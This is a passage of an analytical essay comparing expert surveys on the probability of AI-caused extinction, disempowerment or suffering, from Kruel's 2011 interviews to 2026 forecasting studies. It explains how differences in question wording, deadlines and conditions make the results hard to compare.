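This is a reasonable argument for a low number, but it can't support one as low as 10⁻²⁰. Suppose there is one chance in a million that Carrier is wrong about infrastructure, and that if he is wrong, the chance of an uncontrollable AI is one in a thousand. The probability is then at least one in a billion, which is a hundred billion times his upper limit. Readers called his figures wildly overconfident. The figures are also hard to reconcile with his advice about Siri, Apple's assistant. He thought there might be as much as a 1% chance of Siri becoming an AGI within ten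 years unless Apple limited it, and wanted the company to pay an expert about $250,000 a year to monitor it.

Carrier's probability of human extinction varies widely with what "badly done" and "extinction" mean. It is about 50% if "badly done" means AI that humans cannot stop, and practically zero if it means AI that merely goes wrong. He also gave a probability above 90% that humans would go extinct by choosing to become something else, with even odds of that happening by the year 3000.

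### Who answered and who did not

AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees, one more than XiXiDu lists on the series page. Neither gives the number of people Kruel emailed, so the response rate can't be calculated. Kruel wrote to people readers suggested, famous researchers, people listed on Wikipedia, and authors he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning".

This probably brought in too many people who were trying to build AGI. AI Impacts classes 10 of the 27 interviewees with usable forecasts of human-level AI as AGI researchers, though Franklin described the AGI movement at the time as "still marginal within the AI community". It's harder to say which way this skewed the answers about extinction. Legg, Wang and Richard Loosemore all worked on AGI. Legg was among the most worried, but Wang saw no sense in assigning a probability, and Loosemore thought that any design unstable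 enough to be dangerous would never become intelligent enough to do harm.

The people who declined don't clearly lean toward high or low estimates either. Alongside one round of interviews, Kruel posted eleven anonymous replies, most of them refusals. One expert's employer didn't allow such interviews. Another supported asking experts for probabilities, but only experts who knew the subject, and offered to be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". A third considered speculation about AI a waste of time and would presumably have given a low figure. A fourth predicted that Kruel would get simple answers from some people and would find them "confusing or confused".

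The answers weren't independent. Kruel's email named earlier interviewees, and some respondents had read what those people said. Rohrer had been enjoying the earlier replies before he sent his own, which he called "wild-ass guesses". Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Two low answers from people who have read each other's replies are weaker evidence than two reached separately.

AI Impacts uses 20 complete sets of answers to calculate median dates for human-level AI, but it does not calculate a median for extinction. It quotes what it calls "an arbitrary selection" of replies to that question. The selection omits Legg's and Loveland's replies, the two that would most surprise someone who had read only the summary.

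It was right not to calculate a median for extinction, because the estimates cover different periods. Nilsson's is for one century, Legg's for a single year after human-level AI, and Loveland's for the whole future. The median also depends on how Carrier's answer is counted. The ten numerical answers have a median of about 0.1% if he is counted at practically zero, but somewhere between 0.1% and 1% if he is counted as expecting humans to replace themselves.

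## How later surveys define the worst outcomes

Researchers who surveyed experts after Kruel reached many more people and usually worded their questions more carefully, but they did not separate extinction from suffering as he did. Most put the worst outcomes into a single category or defined them by the number of deaths. None of the questions in the table below is about the probability of human suffering on its own.

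### One category for everything terrible

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, while Kruel was still publishing interviews. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

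This design avoids two problems with Kruel's question. It makes an assumption about what the machines can do, so respondents don't have to decide what "badly done" means. The five probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the outcomes can't overlap, whereas Kruel left it unclear whether his did.

However, nobody can tell which outcomes respondents counted in the bottom category. Under Bostrom's definition, it includes both permanent tyranny and painless human extinction. It probably excludes a century of misery followed by a full recovery, because the question is about the long run.

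Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the bottom category an average probability of 18%. People who had attended conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave an average of 24%. The most-cited AI authors gave 8% and members of a Greek AI association gave 6%, for a combined average of about 7%.

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a very similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The question is about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which are more capable than the machines Müller and Bostrom assumed. The worst of its five categories is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

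The "e.g." lets respondents decide what else is as bad as extinction. Those who share Kruel's ranking could include a future full of suffering, while those who think any survival is better than none could leave it out. The median probability given to this category was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Such rule could cause a great deal of suffering, but the answers can't be converted into a probability. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous.

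### Extinction or disempowerment

The 2022 and 2023 surveys also included a more specific question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. The idea is much older. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 computer scientists from the early 1970s on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

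Adding disempowerment brings in futures that Kruel's two-part question left out, but the word "similarly" makes it unclear which ones count. It seems to limit the question to disempowerment that is as severe as extinction. Respondents might disagree about whether to count a comfortable life under machines that humans can't overrule, since some might think it far better than being dead.

In 2023 each participant received one of three versions of the question. Participants who estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome gave a median of 5%, as did those given the same question with a 100-year limit. Those who estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it gave a median of 10%.

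These medians are hard to reconcile, because a disaster caused by humans failing to control advanced AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances and can't be more likely than all such disasters combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the version about control also had a higher median in 2022, at 10% against 5% for the basic one, so the difference probably wasn't a fluke of one sample. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may have made disaster easier to imagine. The phrase "badly done AI" could have had the same effect on Kruel's respondents.

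The mean answer was also higher for the basic version (16.2%) than for "extremely bad" outcomes (9%), even though the question about those outcomes told respondents to assume that very capable machines exist. Dividing 100% among five categories may have lowered the second figure, or some people may not consider disempowerment extremely bad.

In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues suggest, based on similar answers to the different questions, that people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. This is weak evidence, because two categories can have the same median and contain different futures. Only a separate question could establish how much of the 5% was for a future in which people survive and suffer.

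The definition can greatly change a respondent's estimate. The alignment researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed anonymously would answer 25% to a question about extinction alone by 2100, but at least 85% to the joint question if they considered the disempowerment severe enough to count.

The researcher's reasons make it even harder to work out how much suffering they expect. They think the only stable states in the long run are runaway competition that leads to extinction and a permanent totalitarian order that locks in its values. They liken the second to a "North Korean/Amish state". A permanent North Korea and a permanent Amish community both count as disempowerment in the 85%, but most people would expect prolonged suffering in the first and not necessarily in the second.

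The same ambiguity affects p(doom), shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The article lists individual estimates together, including around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", but the article doesn't specify what Musk or Yampolskiy meant, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI rather than different definitions of doom. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who is also listed, put the chance at 10% to 20% and said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild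 guess".

### Counting deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, defined the worst outcomes by the number of people killed. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

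The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Lowering the threshold from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity therefore multiplied the medians by four to six.

These thresholds are much easier to apply than "badly done AI" or "humans suffer", because a census could in principle show whether either has been crossed. But they don't account for how the survivors live. If AI enslaved eight billion people and kept them alive, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions. Humanity would count as extinct if only a few thousand people survived, even if they lived happily on an island.

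The experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', even though both groups had the same clearly defined threshold and deadline. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

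The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold again in May and June 2026, this time asking for forecasts under different rates of AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are conditional probabilities like Kruel's, but forecasters didn't have to judge whether the AI had been built badly.

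The same panel answered a question about democracy that comes closer to asking about lasting oppression. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. The question used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to classify political systems. This is only an indirect way of asking about suffering, because a country's political system doesn't determine whether its people are miserable or content.

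### Lost value

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose a definition that doesn't require any deaths. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked for the chance that the future turns out to be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. The median answer was 20% for the question where the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% for the one where the cause was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them wanted.

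Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the best future humanity could achieve is worth 100, a pleasant but limited one 10, extinction 0, and a future of mass suffering minus 100. The last three are all drastically worse than the first, so they all count under Bensinger's wording. Kruel's two labels were meant to separate extinction from suffering. Those outcomes are 100 points apart on this scale, but Bensinger's question doesn't measure the difference.

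One respondent complained that the wording could mean either that the future is "far better than the present" but could have been better still, or that it has "very negative utility". The respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise and said the answer would have been lower if only the terrible futures counted. Another respondent imagined a future in which a drug keeps everyone happy and humanity settles for living like monks. Nobody suffers in that future, but some people would consider it an enormous loss.

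Bensinger's wording has one advantage over Kruel's, because "the overall value of the future" can include animals and artificial minds. Respondents who care about those minds could count their suffering as lost value. But they couldn't report it separately, and the medians don't show how many respondents counted it.

In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which existential risk scenarios were most likely, and 75 responded. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) kept to the existential framing even though the researchers contacted included specialists in suffering risks at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

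### Very low well-being

A small Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023 came closest to Kruel's "humans suffer". It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end of the project, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

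The institute also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, major declines in population and "very low self-reported well-being". The medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, much closer than their earlier estimates, which had differed by a factor of more than 160.

Low self-reported well-being is a much better description of suffering than Kruel's because it sets a minimum for how bad things must be, and researchers already measure it by asking people how their lives are going. But the institute combined it with population decline and extinction, so two people could both answer 40% even if one expects widespread misery and the other expects extinction.

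It is also unclear why the two groups came closer together. The longer question added new outcomes and extended the deadline by more than nine centuries, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using the published medians. The deadline probably mattered, because the sceptics expected AI to become powerful but thought its effects would take longer. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Dyer had told Kruel that humans were certain to lose their dominance, and these forecasters were in effect disagreeing about when that would happen.

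### Why the numbers don't form a trend

The table sets out what each question asked. Unless it says otherwise, the result is a median.

| Year | Respondents | Condition | Worst outcome | Deadline | Result | Suffering separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 AI experts and conference participants (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines can do most human jobs | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None | Mean 18% | No |
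| 2016, 2022, 2023 | Machine-learning researchers, 2,704 of them in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | 5% each time | No |
| 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger) | None | Drastic loss of future value because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | None | 30% | No |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | None | Over 10% of humans die within five years because of AI | 2100 | 2.13% and 12% | No |
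| 2022 | Same groups | None | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | No |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | None | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% | No |
| 2023 | 655 AI researchers (same survey) | None | Same | 100 years | 5% | No |
| 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants (Forecasting Research Institute) | None | Extinction, major population decline or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 30% and 40% | No, combined with the rest |
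| 2026 | Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Over 10% of humans die within five years because of AI | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | No |

Experts may well have become more worried about AI since Kruel's interviews, but comparing his results with the surveys in this table can't establish it. His ten numerical answers have a median of about 0.1% on one way of counting them, and the AI Impacts surveys have a median of 5%, a fiftyfold difference over about a decade.

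Kruel's question was conditional on badly done AI, while many of the later questions have no condition. Someone who answers an unconditional question must also allow for the chance that nobody ever builds dangerous AI, which lowers the estimate. Most of Kruel's respondents gave a probability of extinction, while the 5% also covers disempowerment or whatever else people considered extremely bad. Kruel's respondents also answered for very different periods, and the main AI Impacts questions set no deadline.

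*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience being self-selected and partly to the changes in wording and the advances in AI since 2023.

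Most of Kruel's respondents knew that he would publish their answers under their names, so a researcher in 2011 who privately gave extinction a 5% chance might have hesitated to say so on a public forum. AI Impacts, by contrast, promised anonymity, paid participants $50 and kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about risk.

The format of the answer may also have mattered. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The effect is probably weaker for AI researchers, who are more used to small probabilities, but nobody knows by how much. Kruel let people answer in words or numbers.

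The AI Impacts surveys come closest to asking similar people the same question over time, which is necessary for measuring a trend. Their median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents did. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The journal version of her paper came out that October and covers only 2022 and 2023.
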